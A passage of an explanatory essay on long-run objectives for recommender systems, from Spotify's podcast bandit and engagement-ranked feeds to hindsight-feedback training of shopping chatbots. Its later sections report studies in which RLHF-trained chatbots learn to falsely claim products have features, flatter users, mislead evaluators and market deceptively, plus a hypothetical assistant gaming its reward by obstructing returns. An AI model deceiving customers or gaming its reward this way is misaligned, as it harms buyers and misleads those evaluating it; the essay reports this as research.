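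The reported gains also include only listening that began with a tap on the shelf, so some of the gains may have replaced other listening. Replacement probably doesn't explain all of them, because overall podcast listening rose when Maystre and colleagues tested the earlier system.

### Early signals on other platforms

A surrogate outcome is a short-term result that researchers use in place of a later one, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. A common way to combine several surrogates into one forecast is the surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind it:

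- Unconfoundedness: within the experiment, nothing hidden influences both who gets the treatment and how they respond.
- Surrogacy: once the surrogates are known, the treatment gives no further information about the long-run outcome.
- Comparability: the surrogates predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new.

Spotify's filter is less vulnerable to a failure of surrogacy than a fixed proxy is, because it replaces each day's forecast with observed data until the two months are complete. It relies heavily on comparability, since everything it infers about a new show's second month comes from older shows.

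Evidence from elsewhere suggests short-term results are often good enough for deciding whether to launch a change. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which 14-day forecasts were consistent with 63-day results 95 percent of the time. Of the changes that qualified for launch based on the forecasts, 79 percent also qualified based on the long-run results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same metric.

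This is compatible with the failure of the day-two proxy, because ranking podcasts requires putting hundreds of shows in the right order, while a launch decision only requires knowing whether one change helps or hurts. Spotify's filter also follows the experts' advice in a way, since its early signal is the first part of the outcome it estimates.

The workshop did identify exceptions, including changes to content quality. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, time spent fell at first, but a year later it was higher than in the control group. A 60-day count could miss such a slow effect.

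Optimizing for a surrogate can make a system's choices worse. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) examined push notifications at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, where the outcome that mattered was a conversion within 30 days. Users with a stronger same-day signal were more likely to convert. But ranking the five messages by that signal nearly reversed their order by conversion, with a rank correlation of about −0.8, so a bandit trained on the signal would have favored the messages that converted worst. This is known as the surrogate paradox, and it can happen if keen customers tap and buy more whatever they receive, while a teasing message draws taps from people who won't buy. Five messages are too few to establish the pattern at Thumbtack, but Lee and colleagues reproduced the paradox on public data where the right answer was known.

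### Shows that stop behaving like older shows

The theory behind the impatient bandit assumes that new shows come from the same distribution as old ones. The 2023 replay supports this assumption over a short gap, because a prior from one autumn worked on shows from the following winter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of when a prior learned from past data will be accurate.

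An outside event can make the assumption false. Suppose a daily election podcast launches five weeks before the vote. Its first listeners come back almost every day, so the filter, which was trained on ordinary shows, forecasts a strong second month. After the vote, most of them stop listening. The forecast falls as days without listening are recorded, but by then the system has recommended the show to many people based on the earlier forecast.

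The model may also be slow to adjust after a show changes. It assumes that people who try a show at different times respond in the same way, and it counts days from each person's first listen without using the calendar date. If a popular host quits, and there are 900 complete records from before the departure and 100 from after it, the model gives every record equal weight. An engineer could discard the older records, but only after someone noticed that the show had changed.

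Producers could also weaken the link between early and late listening. The experts in the workshop described a team that finds day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement, then sends a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises but no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before. A podcast that released all its best episodes in the first week could similarly affect Spotify's filter.

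### What a count of active days leaves out

The long-run reward still measures listening, which isn't the same as benefit to the listener. It counts active days, so two minutes of a show count as much as two hours. Somebody who plays every episode of a weekly podcast on the day it comes out has only eight or nine active days in 60, while a fan of a daily news bulletin could have 60.

Spotify still uses shorter-term rewards as well. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a system that Spotify has used since March 2025 to balance music, podcasts and other content. The system's reward is short-term engagement, and its developers leave long-term satisfaction to future work.

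One alternative is to ask people how satisfied they are. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a model trained partly on questionnaire answers and tested live on a short-video platform. Watch time and reported satisfaction both rose, but the test lasted only seven days.

Surveys are expensive and people tire of them, so a platform has to choose when to ask. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, designed a bandit for this kind of problem. After each recommendation it receives a free early signal and then decides whether to pay for a measurement of the real outcome, within a fixed budget. A measurement is more likely where the candidate policies disagree about what to recommend and where the early signal leaves much uncertainty. The bandit then learns from

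estimate = h + (Q/ρ)(Y − h)

where h is the outcome predicted from the early signal, ρ is the probability of measuring, Q is 1 if the measurement takes place and 0 otherwise, and Y is the real outcome. Suppose the prediction is 0.6, the person's true satisfaction is 0.8, and the chance of a survey is 25 percent. With a survey the estimate is 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4, and without one it is 0.6. The average is 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is correct even though the prediction was wrong. A poor early signal therefore makes learning slower without changing its target. So far the evidence comes from simulations and a public dataset of video viewing. On the video data, the advantage over a method that ignored the early signal when choosing what to measure was largest at intermediate budgets.

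## Social media feeds ranked by immediate engagement

Spotify's podcast model tries to predict two months of listening. A typical social media feed, like X's For You feed, ranks posts by a weighted sum of the reactions it predicts in the next few seconds or minutes:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + w₄ × expected seconds of viewing

The platform chooses the weights used to rank posts. Suppose two posts compete for the top of someone's feed on a Monday. One is a rumor that the dam above the town is about to fail, and the other is a notice that Friday is the last day to buy flood insurance.

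| | Weight | Dam rumor | Insurance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a like | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a reply | 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Expected seconds of viewing | 0.05 | 20 | 12 |
| Score | | 1.8 | 0.9 |

A formula that ranks posts by immediate engagement does not account for whether a post later proves useful or users regret the time they spent on it. Suppose someone stays up on Monday night arguing about whether a dam is safe. On Tuesday, inspectors find that the dam is sound, and the person regrets staying up. A month later the river floods, and people who acted on a notice about flood insurance can claim for the damage.

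Recalculating the score on Tuesday could make the ranking worse. If people reply to say the rumor is false, its predicted chance of a reply might rise to 8 percent, which would lift its score to 2.2. The insurance notice might get its likes after the flood, when it is too late to buy insurance. A platform can add negative weights for hiding or reporting a post, but those help only if people notice the problem while looking at the post.

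### Why optimizing for reactions can widen the gap

Engagement ranking is a common example of AI misalignment, in which an AI system fails to do what people actually want. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that these systems do their assigned job of predicting behavior well, but that this behavior is a poor guide to people's goals. Fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and consistent. A model trained to predict reactions therefore learns more about what tempts or provokes a person than about what they would choose on reflection.

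Optimizing for an imperfect proxy can make it a much worse guide to value. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts available to a feed are bait, which gets strong reactions but has little value. A random selection would be about 10 percent bait. If bait makes up 40 of the 50 posts with the highest predicted engagement, a feed of those 50 is 80 percent bait. Engagement may be a fair guide to the value of most posts, but the ranker selects those with the highest predictions, which are more likely to be exceptions.

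Reactions to that feed become training data for the next model, and people who post learn what gets attention. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which listeners saw unfamiliar songs ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings. The songs' quality, measured in a control group, predicted their success poorly.

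Lerman bases the paper's argument on other people's experiments and acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed. The claim that quick reactions are a biased sample of what people want is better supported than the claim that ranking by them harms whole societies.

### How far ahead a user has to look

A user could try to correct the feed by refusing to click on tempting posts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models when this works. In the model, the user's deliberate side ("system 2") decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive side ("system 1") decides how long to stay. The algorithm optimizes for viewing or listening time and learns from what the user accepts and refuses.

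One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer keeps this person listening for 10 minutes on average, and calm music for 4. If the person accepts whatever comes, the algorithm does better by recommending the singer. Calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm only if

chance of accepting the singer × 10 minutes < 4 minutes

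The person therefore has to refuse the singer more than 60 percent of the time, each time giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

Shirali shows that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm toward what they value, while for everyone else the algorithm's objective prevails. In a simplified example, suppose the singer gives 3 units of benefit per recommendation, calm music gives 5, and the algorithm switches to calm music after four refusals in a row. The user loses 12 units by refusing and then gains 2 more units per recommendation than before, so it takes six recommendations to make up the loss. Refusing therefore benefits only users who look more than ten recommendations ahead.

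The critical horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort can shorten it a great deal. Suppose the app has a "not what I want" button, each press takes half a unit of effort, and four presses change the algorithm's recommendations as much as four refusals would. The person can keep listening while pressing, so the total effort is only 2 units, and the first better recommendation makes up for it. The break-even point falls from ten recommendations to five.

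The model assumes that the algorithm responds optimally to its users' strategies, which real platforms may not do. It also assumes that users know which items they would prefer on reflection. It is therefore a good model of temptation, but it doesn't cover the dam rumor, because users can't refuse a post for being false before they know that it is.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Researchers have also tested feeds that rank by something other than engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment around the 2024 presidential election with 9,386 people in the United States on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts on a page to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The researchers randomly assigned each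 person to one of five rankers or to a control group that kept the platform's own ranking. Three of the rankers came from a competition, and the researchers chose the other two.

The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party's supporters than toward the other party's. The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group, with polarization and reported experience in standard deviations and time in minutes per day. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

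| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
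| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that broke party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

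With all five rankers combined, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between the parties on a 100-point scale of warmth narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, though that result alone is significant only at p < 0.1. Stray and colleagues compare this narrowing with a long-run rise in the gap of about 0.6 points a year in the United States.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations (p < 0.01). They answered questions about whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts people valued.

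The paper's combined figures for the change in time spent are −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. These nearly match its figures for the two bridging rankers alone, so one set may contain an error. A plain average of the five separate results gives about −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13. Average time rose on X in both cases, so moving away from a platform's own ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend there.

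The experiment found no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't improve news knowledge. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose slightly.

The polarization result wouldn't be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing the ten primary outcomes the researchers registered in advance, although the decline in reported experience probably would be. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, polarization fell about half as much, and that fall wasn't statistically significant. But Stray and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that found drops of 2.1 and 0.96 points on the same scale, which makes a small real effect more plausible.

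The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 3,739 completed the final survey, although the treatment and control groups completed follow-up surveys at similar rates. Three of the rankers started in October, so their users had seen altered feeds for little more than three months by the final survey. The experiment also couldn't measure how people would change what they post if a whole platform adopted one of these rankers.

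None of the five rankers rescored posts after later events, so the experiment tests a different ranking objective, not a way to update old scores. The bridging rankers scored a post's wording, and a calm, compassionate post keeps its high score after its facts turn out to be wrong. The rankers that added posts dealt with time mainly through age limits. Two days after the election, the Diverse Approval team cut the maximum age of added posts from five days to one and excluded anything from before November 6, because older posts would have seemed out of date. An age limit removes old posts that are still useful and lets through new ones that have already been disproved.

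### Surveys and studies of regret

Platforms can also ask people what they think of their feeds. Stray and colleagues put a survey question into participants' feeds each week. One was about whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. None of the questions showed a significant effect in the results, which cover about 10,800 answers. The experiment's extension recorded 84 million likes, shares and other reactions, so a ranking model would have thousands of reactions to learn from for every answer. An answer about the whole feed also doesn't identify the post that caused the feeling.

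Studies of regret measure whether people, on reflection, wish they had spent the time differently. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people for seven days. An app logged their phone use, a cheap smartwatch recorded signals such as heart rate, and the participants answered questions after 1,445 social media sessions.

Regret depended mainly on the gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent. This gap predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). In a model that included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18 and the gap remained the stronger predictor. People also regretted sessions more at night and after using a productivity app.

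Ahmed and colleagues review larger studies with similar findings. One study of 86,402 app sessions found that a session's length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic it felt. Another, based on more than 34,000 phone screenshots, found that about 60 percent of sessions drifted from their original purpose.

This is a problem for any ranker that gives viewing time a fixed positive weight. A planned 40-minute catch-up with friends and a 5-minute check that turns into 40 minutes of scrolling count equally. A platform could ask people how long they intend to stay, or try to predict regret. Ahmed and colleagues used only phone data from before a session to predict whether regret would be above the median, and achieved an average AUC of 0.732. Adding smartwatch data raised it to 0.740. But the predictions were good enough to use for only 5 of the 19 people with sufficient watch data.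 The participants were mostly undergraduates who used social media heavily, so the exact figures may not hold for other groups.

Regret reported after a session is also an early judgment. A person who enjoyed reading about the dam on Monday would report no regret that night but might feel differently on Tuesday. Researchers have gone further with shopping assistants, waiting until the outcome is known before asking for feedback.

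### Steering a feed with stated preferences

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that lets people describe in words what they want from their YouTube Shorts feed, such as more scientific fun facts and no video games. A language model expands each request into a list of relevant topics, which the extension compares with the title, description and three still images of each upcoming video. If a match is uncertain, the extension asks the person while the video is on screen and uses the answer to refine the list.

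Compass then deletes videos from the feed that match an "avoid" request. If fewer than 6 percent of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "see more" request, it searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. If that doesn't work quickly enough, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed. In Shirali's terms, the software does much of the signaling, so the user needs less foresight.

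The test lasted 10 days and involved 15 people, each asked to complete up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version in which they had to open a settings page to change their requests or realign the feed. On average, 49.3 percent of the videos in the Compass feeds matched a "see more" request, compared with 20.3 percent in the other feeds. Those videos took up 58.7 percent of viewing time with Compass and 21.0 percent without it. The two groups did not differ significantly in the variety of videos or the amount of unwanted content they saw.

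Much of the difference arose because people seldom use a settings page. Compass users refined their requests 11.5 times on average, while the seven people in the other group made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the tool existed. This suggests that a control people have to remember to use will do little, even for those who say they want it.

Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because their sample was small and came from a university population. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds but didn't rate their time as significantly better spent. Their requests were also mostly about topics. Compass can find more science videos, but it can't detect that one of them relied on a study that a journal later retracted.

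### What engagement gets right

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that reactions are plentiful, require no effort from the user, and reveal interests that people wouldn't think to write down. In Shirali's model, maximizing engagement also serves users who spend their time on what truly interests them. At Spotify, early listening helped predict the 60-day reward.

Replacing the engagement signal also has drawbacks. Barua and colleagues note that feeds built entirely from stated preferences take effort to set up and lose what the platform has learned from its users' behavior. Where a platform allows custom feeds, only a small fraction of people build one. Compass itself depends on YouTube's engagement-based algorithm to find most of its videos. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one of the two rankers that significantly reduced polarization also made people's experiences worse.

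Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar case to reporters in Australia in September 2026. He warned that without ranking algorithms Instagram would be far less engaging and less interesting, and that creators who rely on the app to reach an audience would suffer (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). A fall in engagement wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about whether engagement measures what people want. The claims about interest and creators are more relevant, but they need other evidence, such as whether people still choose the ranked feed after trying an unranked one.

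### Chronological feeds and Australia's new law

Mosseri was responding to a planned Australian law that will let users choose their default feed. The government set out the plan on September 8 in the Prime Minister of Australia's media release *My feed, My Way* (2026). Platforms will have to ask new and existing users over 16 whether their default feed should include personalized recommendations or show only the friends and creators they follow. Some reports described the plan as a switch to chronological feeds by default, but it leaves the choice to users, and the release doesn't specify the order of posts in the feed without recommendations.

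Parliament passed the law on November 25 (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*), with a 12-month transition (GeekRadar, 2026, *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands*). *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless a user turned them on. Experience with Compass's settings page suggests that they have a point about defaults, although a notification that asks everyone to choose is harder to overlook than a settings page.

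Platforms have repeatedly said that people claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less with them. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) asks whether less engagement would be bad, since people might spend less time scrolling. The benefits for politics may be small. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarization, and a study of X that also found no change in hostility between parties.

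A chronological feed removes the incentive to provoke reactions, but it ignores later value too, because a post's position depends only on when it appeared. If someone posted the dam rumor an hour after the insurance notice, the rumor would be higher on Monday, and by Wednesday both would be far down the feed. The inspectors' finding would appear above the rumor, but only for people who follow the inspectors or someone who shares it. Nothing would bring the insurance notice back up on Thursday, when people had one day left to buy insurance.

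## Shopping assistants trained on feedback given after the outcome

A shopping assistant such as Amazon's Rufus is a curation system. The customer describes what they need, and the chatbot picks one or two products out of everything on sale. Customers usually rate the conversation when it ends, before they have the product. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares what a chatbot learns from these early ratings with what it learns from ratings given after the customer finds out how the purchase went.

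### How human feedback trains a chatbot

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further to make its answers useful, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices:

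chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that A is preferred to B is 73 percent. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The PPO algorithm does this by scoring new answers that the chatbot generates during training. The DPO algorithm trains the chatbot directly on the recorded comparisons, without a reward model.

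Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role in training, although developers now also use synthetic data generated from written principles. They point out that most preference data capture what people like in the short term. A known side effect is sycophancy, in which a model flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy.

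### An early rating is a prediction

The quality of a chatbot's advice about buying a television depends on how the television turns out. A customer who rates the advice before delivery is rating the outcome they expect, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation.

To state the problem exactly, let

- zᴴ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation;
- θᴴ be the customer's preferences;
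- s be the state of the world, including what the television can really do;
- EU(s, zᴴ; θᴴ) be the total benefit the customer can expect from then on, given that world and the decisions they will make.

The foresight value, V→, is the average benefit according to the customer's own beliefs bᴴ:

V→(zᴴ; θᴴ) = E[EU(s, zᴴ; θᴴ)], with s drawn from bᴴ(· | zᴴ)

The hindsight value, V←, takes the same average over the predictions Pᵂ of a world model, which is a simulator of what happens next and has its own information zᵂ:

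V←(zᴴ; θᴴ) = E[EU(s, zᴴ; θᴴ)], with s drawn from Pᵂ(· | zᵂ)

The chatbot can change bᴴ by talking to the customer. It can't change Pᵂ, provided that the simulator never sees the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and asks about a television whose resolution the catalog doesn't give. Buying it is worth +1 if it turns out to be 8K and −1 if not, and buying nothing is worth 0. After an honest answer ("not specified"), the customer puts the chance of 8K at 30 percent, which gives the purchase an expected value of −0.4, so they don't buy. After a false "yes", they put the chance at 95 percent, which raises the expected value to +0.9. They buy the television and give the chatbot a high rating, so early ratings reward the false answer.

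Now suppose a simulator produces the outcome before the customer gives a rating. The true chance of 8K is 30 percent, but the simulator uses 40 percent. The simulated purchase averages −0.2 whatever the chatbot said. The false answer leads to that purchase and the honest answer leads to a score of 0, so the honest answer scores higher despite the simulator's error.

This argument holds only if the simulator's errors are independent of what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise, the chatbot's claim that the television is 8K could lead the simulator to produce a future in which it is.

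Even an independent simulator can make harmful errors. If it put the chance of 8K at 60 percent, the purchase would average +0.2 and the chatbot would again be rewarded for the false answer. The chatbot gains nothing by just raising the customer's hopes, but it still gains by talking people into purchases that the simulator overrates. An imperfect simulator is safe only if its errors don't change which decision looks best.

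The simulation also has to run for long enough. If the evaluator sees N steps into the future, whatever happens after that can change a comparison between two chatbots by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Take monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, so that the largest possible difference is 20. With no hindsight beyond the starting month, up to 18 of the 20 could still be unknown. After ten months the figure is 6.3, and after fifty it is 0.09. A simulation that stops on the day of delivery leaves out most of what a durable product is worth.

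### The shopping experiment

Each scenario offered three products from one of ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. Each product had a price and eight features, and each feature was present, absent or unspecified, which allows 3⁸ = 6,561 feature combinations per category. The chatbot could see all of this information, but the customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about the one feature they required.

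The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. It consulted the chatbots of two stores, chose one of the three products or none, and then picked the store that had served it better. The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

- Immediate: the customer chose a store straight after the conversations.
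- Partial hindsight: the customer first learned whether the purchase met the requirement.
- Oracle hindsight: the customer first saw the full set of hidden information.

For the shopping task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and set aside 1,200 more scenarios for testing. They did the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

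They scored true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. A product that meets the requirement scores the lowest price of any qualifying product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest qualifying television costs $400 and the customer pays $500, the utility is 0.8.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

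| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together, and oracle hindsight brought them closer still. Immediate satisfaction and utility also diverged in the restaurant and course tasks.

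In the last row of the table, the chatbot's own 7B model replaced the 70B simulator. It simulated outcomes less accurately, but most of the improvement remained. This is the best evidence that the simulator does not need to be perfect, though it covers only moderate errors on a simple question.

A utility of 0.18 is still low, and partial hindsight can leave errors unpenalized. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only one that had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer's utility was 770/950, or 0.81. The feedback didn't penalize the chatbot for omitting the cheaper model because the customer learned only about the one they had bought.

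### What the chatbots learned to do

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, examined how training on immediate feedback had changed the Llama-3-8B chatbot. For the cheapest product in each scenario, the researchers varied the information the chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted. When the feature was unspecified, the chatbot said the product had it in 20.9 percent of cases before RLHF and 84.5 percent after. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

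The researchers also measured what the model treated as true, using the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. By that measure, the model hadn't become much more confused about the products, but its statements to customers depended far less on the information it was given.

Two experiments by other teams support the same conclusion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Models rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing rose 14.0 percent, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

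### Two hundred human customers

Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and one on partial hindsight, with 200 people in the United States. Participants shopped in one of ten scenarios, rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
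|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, so collecting more of them would not have exposed the problem.

The participants played a role, the chatbot's replies were fixed, and most people finished the study in about five minutes. They learned that a television lacked 8K resolution, but they didn't spend money on it or live with it. The study is good evidence that people change their ratings when they learn a hidden fact. It is weaker evidence about slower disappointments, such as a television that is too big for the room.

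### Effects outside the shop

The researchers gave the same chatbots standard tests on other subjects, with no further training. On TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, the original Llama-3-8B scored an average of 0.44 for avoiding false statements, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on partial hindsight. The three versions refused 62, 58 and 71 percent of requests for private email addresses, respectively. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed less, from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and 0.667 with partial hindsight.

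HaluEval tests whether a model can detect invented material in a given answer. Accuracy on its question-answering task fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and was 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback, so hindsight mainly prevented a decline. Most of these differences are small, but their direction is consistent. Notably, training on ratings of shopping advice affected how a model handled private email addresses.

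### Luck

Waiting for a single real outcome has its own problem, because good advice can turn out badly and poor advice can turn out well. Suppose the $500 television fails within a year in 2 percent of cases and the $400 one in 20 percent. Both have the feature the customer needs, and a set that fails scores −1. The expected utilities are

$500 set: 0.98 × 0.8 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.76

$400 set: 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 1 = 0.60

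The $500 set is the better recommendation, but an evaluator who compares one outcome of each will prefer the $400 set whenever it works, which is 80 percent of the time. Collecting more such comparisons doesn't help, since four in five of them will favor the $400 set. The evaluator's choice shows which outcome was better but not how bad the failures were.

Unlike real life, a simulator can produce many outcomes for the same advice. If the evaluator compared averages over 100 simulated outcomes for each television, the $500 set would have the higher average about 98 percent of the time. The hindsight value is an average of this kind, which Liang and colleagues approximate by sampling outcomes over the course of training. Their shopping task hardly tests the difference between sampling and averaging, because a product's features don't depend on luck. For products that can fail, the evaluator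 should compare averages instead of single outcomes.

Averaging removes luck only among the futures that the simulator produces. If the manufacturer shuts down the online service behind the television's smart features two years later, and the simulator never generates that event, even a thousand samples will miss it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may be too little for complex processes with many stages. In their own experiment, the world never changed after the sale, and the customer only learned something that was already true.

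### How far to trust simulated customers

Liang and colleagues checked the simulated evaluator against 30 people in ten scenarios. It matched the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched human choices 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and an evaluator that matched the majority only 75 percent of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of matching it in all ten.

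Larger comparisons are less encouraging. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers on 165 airline and retail service tasks. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of how closely a player resembled human customers, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely objected when the service agent made a mistake. One of them, GPT-5.1, rated the service too high by 18 percent of the scale.

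In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks could vary by 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers were also poorer substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Such customers would probably understate regret, which would weaken the signal hindsight is meant to provide. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as simulators become more capable, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers. Both could be right, because predicting whether a television has 8K resolution is a different skill from predicting how annoyed its owner will be. The human study remains the strongest support for hindsight training, because real people made the choices and gave the ratings.

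### The case for judging plans in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *MONA* against training on outcomes, because a system could earn a high reward through a series of steps its designers wouldn't want. For example, a shopping assistant that also handles returns could learn to recommend cheap products and then make returning them so tedious that most people give up. The sales records would show few returns, so feedback based on them would reward both the recommendations and the tedious returns process.

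In MONA, an overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the future, without seeing what follows. The assistant then has no incentive to set up a later trick that the overseer doesn't understand. When the researchers based that score on a simulated continuation of the task, unwanted strategies returned.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fix sycophancy, since even a single pleasing answer can mislead an overseer, and they don't recommend it for today's systems. Hindsight seems better for an assistant that gives one piece of advice and can't influence what happens next. The case for foresight grows stronger as an assistant gains control over the events or records that people will later use to judge it.

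### Hindsight from real users

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions were rated thumbs-up more often than average. But they were rated thumbs-up much less often than average when people had already acted on the chatbot's value judgments or sent messages it had written for them, and many of those people expressed regret. Hindsight feedback helps only if the person discovers the error. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't discovered that the beliefs were false.

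Collecting real outcomes is possible but slow, and it can reveal effects that a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation cannot. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, 75 percent of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o reported following its advice, yet their well-being didn't improve (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*).

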